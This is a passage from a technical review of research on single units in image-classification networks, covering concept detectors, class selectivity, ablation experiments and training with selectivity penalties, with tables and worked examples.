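| Random rotation of the fifth layer | 80% fewer unique detectors | 51.7%, against 51.9% without rotation |
| Batch normalization in every convolutional layer | significantly fewer | 50.5%, against 50.0% |
| No dropout | fewer for objects, more for textures | 49.2%, against 50.0% |
| Fifth layer three times as wide, no fully connected layers | many more | about half a point lower |

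Batch normalization raised accuracy slightly and reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues' intuition, which they didn't test, is that it evens out the scale of the activations and so makes it easy for the network to rotate its axes during training. In the smaller CIFAR-10 networks of Morcos and colleagues, batch normalization lowered selectivity and raised the information about the class in single feature maps. Units may therefore match fewer concepts while carrying more information about the class, although these results come from different networks.

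Widening the layer produced many more detectors but barely changed accuracy. Going beyond 768 units, to 1,024 or 2,048, added few new concepts. Either AlexNet can't separate any more concepts, or separating more wouldn't help with the task.

Bau and colleagues also compared networks with different tasks and architectures. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of each network's last convolutional layer to recognise 40 human actions in photographs. In this comparison, networks with more unique object detectors did tend to do better. In the extended study, the same was true for three other collections of images.

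This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The networks form two clusters, one trained with human labels and one without. The first has both more object detectors and better features, and this difference alone could produce much of the correlation. The best features for recognising actions came from the ResNet trained on ImageNet, which has fewer unique object detectors than the one trained on scenes. Networks also did better on new tasks that matched their training images, with scene networks better on scenes and ImageNet networks better on objects. A standard linear classifier does equally well on a layer and on a rotated copy of it, so the test can't show that having one concept per unit is useful in itself.

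Zhou, Bau and colleagues also followed single units while they retrained an AlexNet from ImageNet to scenes. Of the 256 units in the fifth layer, 139 kept their concept and 117 changed. One unit that had detected white dogs became a waterfall detector. Most of the changed units' new concepts resembled the old ones, for example in shape (47 units), texture (31) or colour (18). The retrained network was almost exactly as accurate as one trained on scenes from the start. A unit can therefore keep detecting the same visual pattern after all the labels change, but how much information it carries about the new labels has to be measured again.

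### Newer dissection methods

Network Dissection can miss units that respond consistently to one thing. Zhou, Bau and colleagues mention concepts missing from Broden, such as "the corner of a room", and units more specific than its labels, such as one for the legs of wooden stools. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) reports that many detectors with an IoU below 0.04 still respond to a single concept. It also counts the detectors and different concepts in two newer networks, EfficientNet and Inception-v3, but these counts again don't measure information about the class.

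CLIP-Dissect, the method that Dorszewski and colleagues used to name neurons in vision transformers, doesn't need labelled images. It uses CLIP to score how well each word in a long list fits each image, then finds the word whose scores best match the neuron's activations on its strongest images. The match is measured with a score based on mutual information between the neuron and a word, not between the neuron and the class label. As with IoU, a neuron could match "snow" perfectly whether snow occurred in one class or in twenty.

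## What removing selective or informative units does

Selectivity scores, information gain and IoU describe how a unit responds, but not whether later layers use the response. Ablation tests this by fixing the unit's output, normally at zero, and measuring how much the network's performance drops.

### What ablation can show

Suppose the CIFAR-10 unit that fires for the five four-legged animals and carries 1 bit about the label is in the last hidden layer, with a weight of 0.7 to each of the ten class scores. When it fires, all ten scores rise by the same amount. The network's probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores, so removing the unit doesn't change the probabilities. With unequal weights, removing it might still leave the predicted class unchanged if a second, identical unit were enough to put the right class ahead.

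Removing a unit can lower accuracy even when its gain is 0, as with unit B in the shared-noise pair from earlier. B outputs only the brightness of the picture, and the next layer can recognise cats by checking whether A − B is above 0.5. If B is stuck at zero, every cat still passes this test, but so do three quarters of the dogs, and accuracy falls from 100% to 62.5%.

Worse performance after removing a unit doesn't prove that the unit was doing useful work. If two identical units feed a class score with weights of 0.5 and −0.5, their contributions always cancel. Setting one of them to zero leaves the other's contribution uncancelled, which distorts the score.

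The effect of removing a unit also depends on the value at which researchers fix its output. A unit that responds only to cats normally outputs zero on nine out of ten CIFAR-10 pictures, so fixing it at zero affects only the cats, while fixing it at its average also changes its output slightly on the other pictures. If a unit outputs between 5 and 6 on every picture, the next layer has never received a zero from it, and much of the damage would come from the missing constant. Morcos and colleagues removed increasing numbers of feature maps from CIFAR-10 networks and found that fixing them at zero did significantly less damage than fixing them at their averages. Amjad and colleagues found the reverse in a few of their fully connected networks, but the difference was slight.

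Finally, the result depends on how researchers measure the damage. With equally many test pictures per class, the loss in overall accuracy is the average of the losses in the single classes:

$$\Delta_{overall} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c \Delta_c$$

If removing a unit makes the network fail on one class completely and leaves the others alone, overall accuracy falls by at most 10 points with ten classes, 0.27 points with 365 and 0.1 points with 1,000. A unit that fires for one class also has a small information gain, because both measures average over all inputs and most inputs belong to other classes. The loss of accuracy in a single class is more like the information a unit gives when it fires. Much of the dispute over ablation arises because some researchers looked at the loss in overall accuracy and others at the loss in single classes.

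### The case against selective units

Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time from the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks described earlier, and from a fully connected network trained to recognize MNIST digits. They used a rank correlation to compare each unit's selectivity index with the rise in test loss when it was removed. Loss is the quantity that training minimizes, and it is low when the network gives the right class a high probability. A rank correlation is 1 if two measurements put the units in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders and near 0 if the orders are unrelated.

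On MNIST, the correlation between a unit's class selectivity and the damage done by removing it was 0.095, and many highly selective units did almost no damage when removed. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective feature maps tended to do less damage. On ImageNet, removing highly selective maps hurt no more than removing unselective ones. Calculating the correlation for each layer separately showed that nearly all of the negative relationship came from the early layers, with none in the later layers. Removals in early layers also did more damage in general.

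Morcos and colleagues found that mutual information, like selectivity, was generally a poor predictor of the damage from removing a unit. The results for mutual information were a little less consistent, with some relationship in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

They suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that studying networks through these units could be misleading. Part of their argument came from a separate experiment that removed growing numbers of units in random order. Networks trained with some labels randomised, which forces memorisation, lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels. Among 192 CIFAR-10 networks trained with 96 combinations of settings, those that withstood removals better also tended to have higher test accuracy (correlation 0.914). Batch normalization made networks more robust to removals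 and lowered their selectivity.

The random-order results are good evidence that networks that generalize well depend less on any one unit. They are weaker evidence against selectivity, because the argument involves selectivity mainly through batch normalization, which also changes much else in a network.

Morcos and colleagues also warned that they had measured selectivity only for classes, and that the results might differ for features. Leavitt and Morcos cite a study by Ukita in which removing units with high selectivity for edge orientation hurt accuracy more than removing units with low selectivity. According to Amjad and colleagues, this was true in the shallow layers, and removals in the deeper layers had little effect overall.

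### Damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, accepted the finding about overall performance and looked at each class separately. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and on photographs of 365 types of scene.

One unit in the fifth layer of the AlexNet trained on scenes responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points and also reduced it on fountains and hot springs. Removing any single unit in that layer lowered overall accuracy by less than one point, but for more than half of the units, accuracy on at least one class fell by more than 10 points. Removing the emotion neurons in audio models or the wheel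 unit in Martin's thesis had much the same effect.

They also removed units in sequence, each time choosing the one whose removal most lowered accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units had a negligible effect.

Looking only at the worst-hit class makes any removal seem more damaging, because the largest of 365 changes will be sizeable even if the changes are partly chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's axes at random, as in the Network Dissection experiment, and removed one rotated direction at a time. Removing a real unit usually hurt the worst-hit class more than removing a random direction did. Removing real units also reduced overall accuracy more, but the difference was tiny.

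They then asked which properties of a unit went with the damage in the AlexNet trained on scenes:

| Property of the unit | Damage to overall accuracy | Damage to the worst-hit class |
|---|---|---|
| High class selectivity index | less | more, with a particularly strong correlation |
| High correlation between its activation and the predicted probability of some class | less | more, with a particularly strong correlation |
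| High IoU with some concept | less | more, with a weaker correlation |
| Large sum of absolute weights | more | more |

Removing a unit with a higher selectivity index therefore tends to do more damage to one class but less damage on average over all classes. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the result is weaker for concepts because units that match a concept well spread their contribution over many classes, as the snow unit does.

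The same properties helped to predict which class would lose the most accuracy when a unit was removed. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the fifth-layer units of three AlexNets and tested it on the 512 fifth-layer units of two others. It predicted the worst-hit class correctly for 38.7% of the units from the IoU scores for all concepts, 38.3% from the class correlations and 38.1% from the selectivity indices. Chance would be well under 1% if all scenes were equally likely to be worst hit. The differences between the three results are too small to be meaningful, since they correspond to 198, 196 and 195 correct predictions.

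The two sides disagree more about emphasis than about results. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, report a rank correlation of about −0.22 between a unit's selectivity and the loss in the worst-hit class when the unit is removed. The negative sign means that removing more selective units causes larger losses. They call the correlation significant but relatively weak, since some highly selective units were critical for a class and many were unimportant. It accounts for about 5% of the variation in the ranks.

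Zhou and colleagues also trained versions of AlexNet with batch normalization and with extra dropout in the fifth layer. In both, removing a unit did less damage to the class it affected most. Dropout had an especially large effect, although it lowered accuracy by 2% and increased the damage from removals in the fourth layer. They describe this as reducing the class information in each unit. But they measured damage, and Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalization raised the mutual information between single feature maps and the label. Both results are possible if many units carry the same information, because removing one informative unit would then do little damage.

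### Whole networks and single layers

Amjad and colleagues also objected to the original experiment's comparison of units from different layers. They thought that removing one unit at a time shows too little, because most networks have plenty of spare units. They therefore ranked the units by information gain, KL selectivity or entropy, removed them in that order and compared the network's accuracy with its accuracy after random removals.

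Ranking all the units of a network together gave results that agreed with those of Morcos and colleagues. In ReLU networks trained on MNIST with a penalty on large weights, removing the 101 units with the lowest entropy did about as much harm as removing 101 random ones. With dropout, removing the lowest-entropy units left accuracy 51 points lower than random removal did. Removing the units with the lowest KL selectivity was no better than removing random ones.

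These networks had two hidden layers of 100 units, and first-layer units mostly had lower scores than second-layer units. With dropout the separation was almost complete, so removing the 101 lowest-ranked units removed nearly the whole first layer and left the second layer with almost no input. Individual first-layer units carry little information about the label, but the second layer gets all its input from them.

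The rankings worked much better within one layer. The table shows accuracy after removing 80 of the 100 units in the first hidden layer by rank, relative to removing 80 at random, in percentage points.

| Network | Ranking | Lowest-ranked units removed | Highest-ranked units removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU, dropout | information gain | +21.9 | −47.4 |
| FashionMNIST, ReLU, penalty on large weights | KL selectivity | +15.2 | −30.7 |
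| MNIST, sigmoid, penalty on large weights, units fixed at their averages | information gain | +10 | −11 |

Within a layer, removing units with higher scores did more damage. But in the second hidden layer of the MNIST networks, the order of removal made no difference, probably because the units there were highly redundant.

Amjad and colleagues call the conflict between the two kinds of ranking an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that is present within each group vanishes or reverses when someone pools the groups. Here is an invented example with three units in each of two layers:

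| Unit | Information gain, in bits | Accuracy lost when removed, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, unit a | 0.1 | 10 |
| Layer 1, unit b | 0.2 | 20 |
| Layer 1, unit c | 0.3 | 30 |
| Layer 2, unit d | 0.5 | 1 |
| Layer 2, unit e | 0.6 | 2 |
| Layer 2, unit f | 0.7 | 3 |

Within each layer, removing a more informative unit always does more damage, so the rank correlation between information and damage is 1. Across all six units the correlation is −0.54, because the second layer's units are more informative but do the least damage when removed. In real networks too, information and selectivity generally rise with depth, while removing units usually does more damage in early layers.

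The result within layers has several exceptions:

- **Sigmoid units.** Fixing them at zero gave inconsistent results. In one setting, removing the units with the lowest entropy from the first layer left accuracy 43 points below random removal. Zero is a plausible culprit, since a sigmoid unit outputs 0.5 when its input is zero and approaches zero only when its input is strongly negative.
- **Batch normalization combined with dropout.** Here the ranking hardly mattered. Removing the 80 first-layer units with the highest KL selectivity cost only 13 points, and removing the 80 with the lowest was as harmful as removing random ones. Amjad and colleagues suspect their two bins, because batch normalization changes the activations directly.
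- **Very small networks.** In a FashionMNIST network with two layers of 20 ReLU units and dropout, removing the first-layer units with the lowest KL selectivity did more harm than random removal. Amjad and colleagues suggest that a network this small can't afford units that serve a single class.
- **The first layer of CIFAR-10 networks.** Neither low nor high information identified the units that mattered, and random removal was less harmful than either order. The information there may depend on combinations of units.

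In one of the CIFAR-10 networks, more than half of the units in the second hidden layer had an entropy of zero, so by the two-bin measure they carried no information. Removing them still hurt accuracy, so they must have been active on every picture, and the later layers presumably used how strongly they fired.

Units that never fire also make the rankings look better than they are. They score zero and removing them does no damage, so a layer with many of them will show a positive relationship between score and damage even if the scores are useless for ranking the active units. Amjad and colleagues acknowledge that inactive units in wide layers strengthen the correlation. In the CIFAR-10 layer with only about 70 active units, for example, removing all the others had a negligible effect, while removing those 70 left the network unable to classify anything.

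Simpson's paradox can't explain everything that Morcos and colleagues found, because they also calculated the correlation within each layer, and it was negative in the early layers of the CIFAR-10 network. Their convolutional networks normally used batch normalization, and Amjad and colleagues found no clear relationship in that case. Morcos and colleagues also used the selectivity index, which falls as a unit fires for more classes, even when its information gain rises.

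### Selective units in two ImageNet classifiers

A negative relationship inside single layers also appears in larger networks. Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, removed units one by one from the first two fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG-19, a 19-layer network. Each of these layers has 4,096 units. They measured the change in loss on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the five from each class that the networks recognised best. For selectivity they used an index like that of Morcos and colleagues, and also sparseness, which is close to 1 if a unit responds to very few photographs. These are the rank correlations with the damage:

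| Layer | Selectivity index | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, first fully connected | −0.43 | −0.51 |
| AlexNet, second fully connected | −0.09 | −0.08 |
| VGG-19, first fully connected | −0.32 | −0.41 |
| VGG-19, second fully connected | −0.10 | −0.13 |

Most convolutional layers showed a similar negative correlation. Removing any one unit raised the loss only slightly, by a median of 0.02% to 0.06%.

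Kanda and colleagues say it remains unclear why the less selective units matter more. One possible reason is that they carry more information about the class, as idealised units with similar selectivity indices do. The median index in AlexNet's first fully connected layer was 0.90, which, with 1,000 classes, is the index of an idealised unit that fires for about 54 of them. The units they call non-selective are those below the median, so they correspond to idealised units that fire for more than 54 classes. Removing one example unit, with an index of 0.96, lowered the loss by 0.05%, while removing another, with an index of 0.71, raised it by 0.29%. Idealised units with these indices would fire for about 21 and 170 classes and have information gains of 0.15 and 0.66 bits. However, Kanda and colleagues didn't measure information, and Morcos and colleagues found it a poor predictor of the damage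 from removing a unit in their ImageNet network.

Removing some selective units improved AlexNet. In the first fully connected layer, 597 units, or 29% of those with a selectivity index above the median, had a negative effect on performance. Removing them typically raised the loss on the class they responded to most and lowered it on the others. The lower loss on the other classes was nearly guaranteed, since Kanda and colleagues had chosen units whose removal lowered the total loss. The higher loss on the preferred class doesn't follow from that choice, and it agrees with the class-level results of Zhou and colleagues.

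Kanda and colleagues removed many units at once and varied the share of non-selective units in the layer. Networks with a mixture of selective and non-selective units were more accurate than those with only one kind. Selective units are therefore not just a hindrance, and the effect of removing one from an intact layer is a poor guide to the effect of removing them all.

### Ski resorts and the snow unit

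The most detailed evidence on single classes comes from a VGG-16 scene classifier that Bau and colleagues studied in 2020. They removed units from the last convolutional layer, which has 512, and measured balanced accuracy at telling one class from the other 364, where random guessing scores 50%. They ranked the units by their importance to the class on the training photographs and tested the removals on separate photographs, so that chance results in the test photographs couldn't influence which units they removed.

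Feucht and Bau report that removing the snow unit alone lowers accuracy on "ski resort" by 9–10%. The table shows what happened when Bau and colleagues removed larger groups of units.

| Units removed | Balanced accuracy on "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for "ski resort" | 64.0% | not stated |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
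| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Twenty of the 512 units are almost enough to recognise ski resorts, and the other 492 add almost nothing. The pattern was the same for other scenes. Averaged over all 365 classes, removing the 20 units most important to a class lowered balanced accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6%.

Removing the 20 units also reduced accuracy on other classes. If false alarms for "ski resort" were rare, the balanced accuracies imply that the network recognised about 63% of ski resorts before the removal and 7% afterwards. Losing 56 points on one class lowers the average over 365 classes by only 0.15 points. Overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points, so about half a point must have come from the other classes.

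The important units also seem to be shared between classes. Taking the four most important units for each of the 365 classes gives 1,460 places for the layer's 512 units, so a unit is among the top four for almost three classes on average. Units that are among the top four for more classes also match concepts better.

This counts against the idea that the most interpretable units are those dedicated to one class. It doesn't show that matching a concept makes a unit useful, because both properties might reflect what the scenes have in common. Bau and colleagues did not measure information gain, but a unit that helps to recognise several scenes probably has more of it than an equally reliable unit that fires for just one.

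### Pairs of units, retraining and the size of weights

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed units from a small network that classified handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy. It had 20 units in its first hidden layer and ten in its second. Removing one first-layer unit lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points, mostly because the network stopped recognising the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. Removing another lowered accuracy by 11.6 points and mainly affected the digit 1.

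Removing the broad unit did far more damage overall than removing the narrow one. The narrow unit's removal had a visible effect because there were only ten classes, and failing on every digit 1 lowers overall accuracy by about 11 points. In a network with 365 classes, failing completely on one class would lower it by 0.27 points. Four of the 20 units hardly mattered. Removing one unit raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points but lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points.

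Meyes and colleagues also removed units in pairs, which can reveal redundancy that single removals miss. If two units duplicate each other, removing either may do nothing, while removing both does a lot of damage. For an exclusive-or pair, removing either unit destroys the information, so removing the second does no further harm. For one pair, more than half of the 6s became unrecognisable only when both units were removed. Removing two other units together improved accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.2 points, more than the sum of the 3.1 and 0.5 points gained by removing them separately.

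Retraining can also repair damage from removing units. In separate experiments on the two most sensitive convolutional layers of VGG-19, Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of a layer's filters and then trained the network further. After one pass through the training images, top-five accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five best guesses) was within one percentage point of its original value. When they repeated the process until about 80% of a layer's filters were gone, accuracy was still within 4 points of the original. Ablation without retraining measures how much the trained weights depend on a unit, which can be far more than the task requires.

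The size of a unit's weights might predict the damage from removing it better than selectivity or information does. Zhou and colleagues found that weight size predicted both overall and class-specific damage, and Barrett and colleagues call it one of the best signals of a feature map's importance. Meyes and colleagues found that units whose incoming weights had changed most during training tended to matter most. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports that switching off the 0.12% of a language model's neurons that contributed most to their layers' outputs cut performance by 23.5%.

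The rule is much less reliable for single connections. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, set individual weights to zero in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. They use "neuron" to mean a single weight rather than a whole unit. The 10% of weights with the largest values and the 10% whose removal hurt accuracy most overlapped by about 25% at best, when chance would give 10%. Still, removing the largest 10% of weights left accuracy 10–20% below its original level even after retraining, and the lasting damage came from a narrow band around the top 0.1%.

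Leavitt and Morcos argue that studies of selectivity may conflict because they rely on removing single units. They also argue that ablation, even with better rankings or larger groups of units, can show only whether a trained network depends on the selective units it has learned to use, not whether a network needs to learn selective units in the first place.

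## Training networks to have more or less selectivity

Ablation can show that a trained network relies on its snow unit to recognise ski resorts, but another network might recognise them just as well without a snow unit, using many units that each respond a little to snow. To find out whether networks need selective units, researchers have to control selectivity during training. Meta AI compares the question to asking whether selectivity is part of a car's engine or its exhaust, which varies with the car's speed but doesn't propel it.

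### Adding selectivity to the training loss

Leavitt and Morcos added the average selectivity index to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_c y_c\log \hat y_c - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}, \qquad \mu_{SI} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l}\frac{1}{U_l}\sum_{u} SI_{u,l}$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, where y_c is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and ŷ_c is the probability the network gives to class c. In the second term, SI_{u,l} is the selectivity index of unit u in layer l, U_l is the number of units in that layer, and L is the number of hidden layers. Averaging within each layer first keeps the later layers, which have more units, from dominating the result.

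When α is negative, selectivity raises the loss, so training makes units less selective. A positive α has the opposite effect, and a larger magnitude strengthens the effect in either direction. With α = −1, reducing the mean index from 0.35 to 0.22 lowers the loss by 0.13, as much as multiplying the probability of the correct class by about 1.14.

They trained ResNet18 and ResNet50 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 small training images each, and ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10. For each value of α, they trained 20 copies of each network (five for ResNet50) from different random starting weights.

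### Less selectivity cost little and sometimes helped

The table shows how accuracy on test pictures changed when negative values of α reduced the mean selectivity index.

| Network | Mean index without the extra term | Mean index with it | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 |
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | none detectable |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | none detectable |
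| ResNet20 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | about −2 |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | about 0.07 | −0.5 |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 0.03 | about −1 |

ResNet18's accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60% at α = −1, and it was above its original level at every tested value from −0.1 to −2.5. Accuracy fell below the original level only when the mean selectivity index dropped to 0.10 or less. ResNet50's accuracy rose by more than one percentage point.

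Reducing class selectivity in the CIFAR-10 networks didn't improve their accuracy, but lowered it very little. ResNet20 kept its accuracy with less than half of its usual selectivity, and lost only about two percentage points when its units hardly favoured any class over another.

Lowering selectivity made ResNet18 more accurate, but this improvement is less certain to be general than the finding that networks can do without most of their selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos repeated the experiment with d′, which divides the difference between a unit's class averages by the spread of its responses. Across units, d′ and the selectivity index had rank correlations of 0.83 in ResNet18 and 0.90 in ResNet20. Lowering d′ did only modest damage to accuracy, but it didn't make ResNet18 more accurate.

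The effect also depended on the layer. In ResNet18, penalising selectivity in only the first three layers improved accuracy. Penalising it in only the last three improved accuracy by less than half a point, and only when the penalty was weak. In ResNet20, the penalty had little or no effect in the first three layers and lowered accuracy in the last three.

### More selectivity hurt

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all four networks. In ResNet18, the drop was statistically significant even at α = 0.1, the smallest value tested, and accuracy was only about 25% at α = 5. At a strength of 2, networks trained to be less selective were about six percentage points more accurate than those trained to be more selective.

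Rewarding selectivity may lower accuracy partly because a layer of very selective units has too few units to cover all the classes. The early layers of ResNet18 have 64 units each. If each unit responded to only one class, the layer could identify at most 64 of the 200 classes. Images from the other 136 classes would activate none of the units, so the network would have to guess among those classes and couldn't exceed 32.5% accuracy. This can't be the whole explanation, though. The last layers have 512 units each, more than enough for 200 classes, and rewarding selectivity only in the last three also lowered accuracy immediately.

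Leavitt and Morcos tested several other explanations:

- **Dead units.** In ResNet20, rewarding selectivity caused many units to stop firing altogether. They replaced ReLU with a version that passes on a fraction of any negative sum, which removed the dead units but recovered little of the lost accuracy. In ResNet18, no more than 3% of units died even at extreme values of α.
- **Rare firing.** Units might have earned the reward by hardly ever firing. But in ResNet20 at α = 0.7, most units still responded to more than 80% of the pictures, and accuracy had already dropped by five points.
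- **Units stuck with their first class.** The reward might stop a unit from switching to a more useful class during training. In fact, practically all units changed their preferred class at least once. Introducing the reward gradually over the first five epochs (passes through the training pictures) made the damage slightly smaller but didn't remove it.

### Did selectivity move to combinations of units?

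A network could satisfy the penalty and keep its selectivity by learning a rotated version of each layer, like the rotated AlexNet layer described earlier. Single units would look unselective, but combinations of them would be as selective as the units of the unrotated layer.

Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways. The first was canonical correlation analysis, which compares two layers by finding the weighted sums of each layer's units that correlate most strongly with each other. Rotating a layer, or applying any other invertible linear transformation to it, does not change the result.

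Two networks that start from different random weights always differ somewhat, so the check needs a baseline. For each α, the researchers used the distances between every two of the 20 networks trained with that value (190 pairs). They compared these with the distances between each of those networks and each network trained without the penalty (400 pairs). The distances to the networks trained without the penalty were larger for every α in ResNet20 and for every α except the weakest in ResNet18, and they grew with the strength of the penalty. If the penalty had only rotated the layers, the two sets of distances would have been about the same.

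This shows that the penalty did more than rotate the layers, but not that it removed the selectivity, since the layers could have changed in some other way. The second check therefore looked for selectivity directly. Let A be a table of activations with one row per picture and one column per unit. An optimiser searched for the weights W that make the columns of AW as selective as possible:

$$\min_W\;\big(1 - SI(AW)\big) \quad\text{such that}\quad W^{T}W = I$$

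The condition on W keeps the new columns at right angles to each other. Without it, every column could be the same, most selective combination. The researchers optimised W on one set of pictures and measured selectivity on another.

The best combinations of units were always more selective than the single units, as expected. They also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where their selectivity stayed about the same. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that this is because those layers are close to the output. The output layer calculates each class score as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's units, so an accurate network needs combinations in that layer that favour single classes, even if none of its units do.

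The selectivity index used in the second check doesn't directly measure how well a combination of units separates the classes. Some combinations give negative values, which the index can't handle, so the researchers subtracted each column's minimum before calculating it. The index depends on the ratio between averages, so a combination that separates one class perfectly can still score low if its values for the other classes are well above the minimum. But a ReLU unit in the next layer could subtract a constant from that combination and respond only to that class. The check therefore shows that the index fell in most layers even for combinations of units, but not that the classes became harder to separate.

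### What happened to the information

Leavitt and Morcos also measured the mutual information between single units and the label. Penalising selectivity lowered this information in both ResNet18 and ResNet20. Rewarding selectivity raised it in ResNet18, but in ResNet20 the relationship became inconsistent when the reward was strong. Leavitt and Morcos hesitate to draw firm conclusions, partly because Morcos and colleagues had earlier found no clear link between information, selectivity and the damage from removing a unit.

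Batch normalization had the opposite effect, lowering selectivity while raising the information in single feature maps. The formula for units that fire for k of C classes suggests a reason. Information gain peaks when a unit fires for half the classes, where the selectivity index is 0.34 with 200 classes and 0.38 with ten. ResNet18 started with a mean index of 0.35 and ResNet20 with 0.22. Lowering an idealised unit's index from either starting value means it fires for more than half the classes, so its information falls too. The networks without batch normalization had many highly selective maps, and for those a lower index can mean more information.

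Real units are very different from these idealised ones. The average information per unit in the layers of ResNet18 was around 0.02 at most, whereas an on/off unit can carry 1 bit. The study doesn't explain how it estimated the information. This matters because, with 10,000 test pictures and 200 classes, the counting error described earlier could reach about 0.014 bits even with two bins, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

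Less information in each unit doesn't mean less in the layer as a whole. The study didn't measure the joint information, but accuracy sets a minimum for it through Fano's inequality. With 200 equally frequent classes, the label has 7.64 bits of entropy. A network that is right 53.6% of the time leaves at most

$$h(0.464) + 0.464\log_2 199 \approx 4.54 \text{ bits}$$

of uncertainty, so its last hidden layer must carry at least 3.1 bits about the label. For the network trained without the penalty, the minimum is 2.9 bits. Because these are only minimums, they don't show which network's last layer carries more. They do show that units with low average selectivity can jointly carry a lot of information about the label.

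Leavitt and Morcos suggest that correlations between units may help to tell the classes apart, as they did for the shared-noise pair.

### Noisy pictures and deliberate attacks

The experiments so far used clean pictures. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, tested networks trained with the same penalty on two kinds of altered picture. Some had ordinary faults, such as noise or changes in brightness and contrast, at five levels of severity. Others were adversarial, meaning that an attacker had changed them slightly in whatever way best fools a particular network.

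Reducing selectivity made networks more accurate on pictures with ordinary faults. ResNet18's average accuracy on the damaged pictures rose from 13.5% without the penalty to 17% at α = −2. ResNet18 improved on all 15 types of damage, ResNet50 on 14 of 15, and ResNet20, on a CIFAR-10 version of the test, on 14 of 19. Better accuracy on clean pictures doesn't fully explain the gain. Without the penalty, ResNet18's accuracy on damaged pictures was 26% of its accuracy on clean ones. At α = −2, that ratio would be 32% even if accuracy on clean pictures had reached its best value, 53.6%.

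More selectivity made networks more robust to two attacks that changed the input's pixels. One attack moved every pixel a small step in the direction that raised the loss. The other repeated this in many tiny steps, with a limit on the total change to any pixel. Less selective networks did better under weak attacks because they started with higher accuracy, but more selective networks did better as the attacks grew stronger.

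Training methods that improve robustness also changed selectivity. AugMix, which trains a network on randomly altered mixtures of images, lowered the mean selectivity index by about as much as a weak penalty. Training on adversarial images raised it, and stronger attacks during training raised it more.

To explain why less selective networks are more vulnerable to attacks, Leavitt and Morcos measured how networks respond to small changes in a picture. In less selective networks, a small change to the input could change the output more, and the units were more consistent in how strongly they reacted. Activations in early layers also varied in more independent directions. The changes caused by attacks were spread over more directions than those caused by ordinary damage, especially in less selective networks. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that low selectivity gives attackers more to exploit.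 This fits the measurements, but it explains less clearly why the same networks cope better with ordinary noise.

The penalty made no difference on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs chosen because networks get them wrong.

### Selectivity in the first epochs

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* tracked selectivity while ResNet-50 trained on the full 1,000-class ImageNet. The average selectivity index rose sharply during the first epoch in all four groups of layers that follow the network's initial convolution. In the first three groups it then fell within a few epochs and settled at a lower level, while in the last group it stayed high.

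The study also removed units at different points in training. Removing the most selective units from the first and third groups did more damage in the early epochs than later, though this was less clear in the second group. At every stage, removing random units from these three groups did even more damage. In the last group, removing the most selective units did more damage than removing random ones.

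To test whether the early rise matters, the study penalised selectivity in the first three groups with α = −20, far stronger than the best values for Tiny ImageNet. The results depended on when the penalty began:

| When the penalty applied | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the start of training | much lower, with no full recovery after 60 epochs |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onward | almost none |
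| For the first four epochs only | lower at first, recovered by about epoch 20 |

The same pattern appeared in ResNet18 and ResNet34. The study concludes that selective units are necessary early in training and that those in the early and intermediate layers of a trained network are mostly left over from that period. Its tentative explanation is that the network is nearly linear at first. The network's early and late layers respond to images similarly then, so selective units in the early layers could offer a crude shortcut to the correct class.

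"Necessary" seems too strong, because the network that had the penalty for only the first four epochs still caught up. Rewarding selectivity in the first epochs, or in just one of them, also lowered accuracy, so any strong interference in the first epoch may do harm, whether it lowers selectivity or raises it. The penalty at α = −20 is strong. With a mean index of about 0.3, it adds about 6 to the loss, compared with a classification loss of 6.9 for random guessing among 1,000 classes. But a penalty of the same strength did almost no harm when it started one epoch later, so its strength can't be the only explanation.

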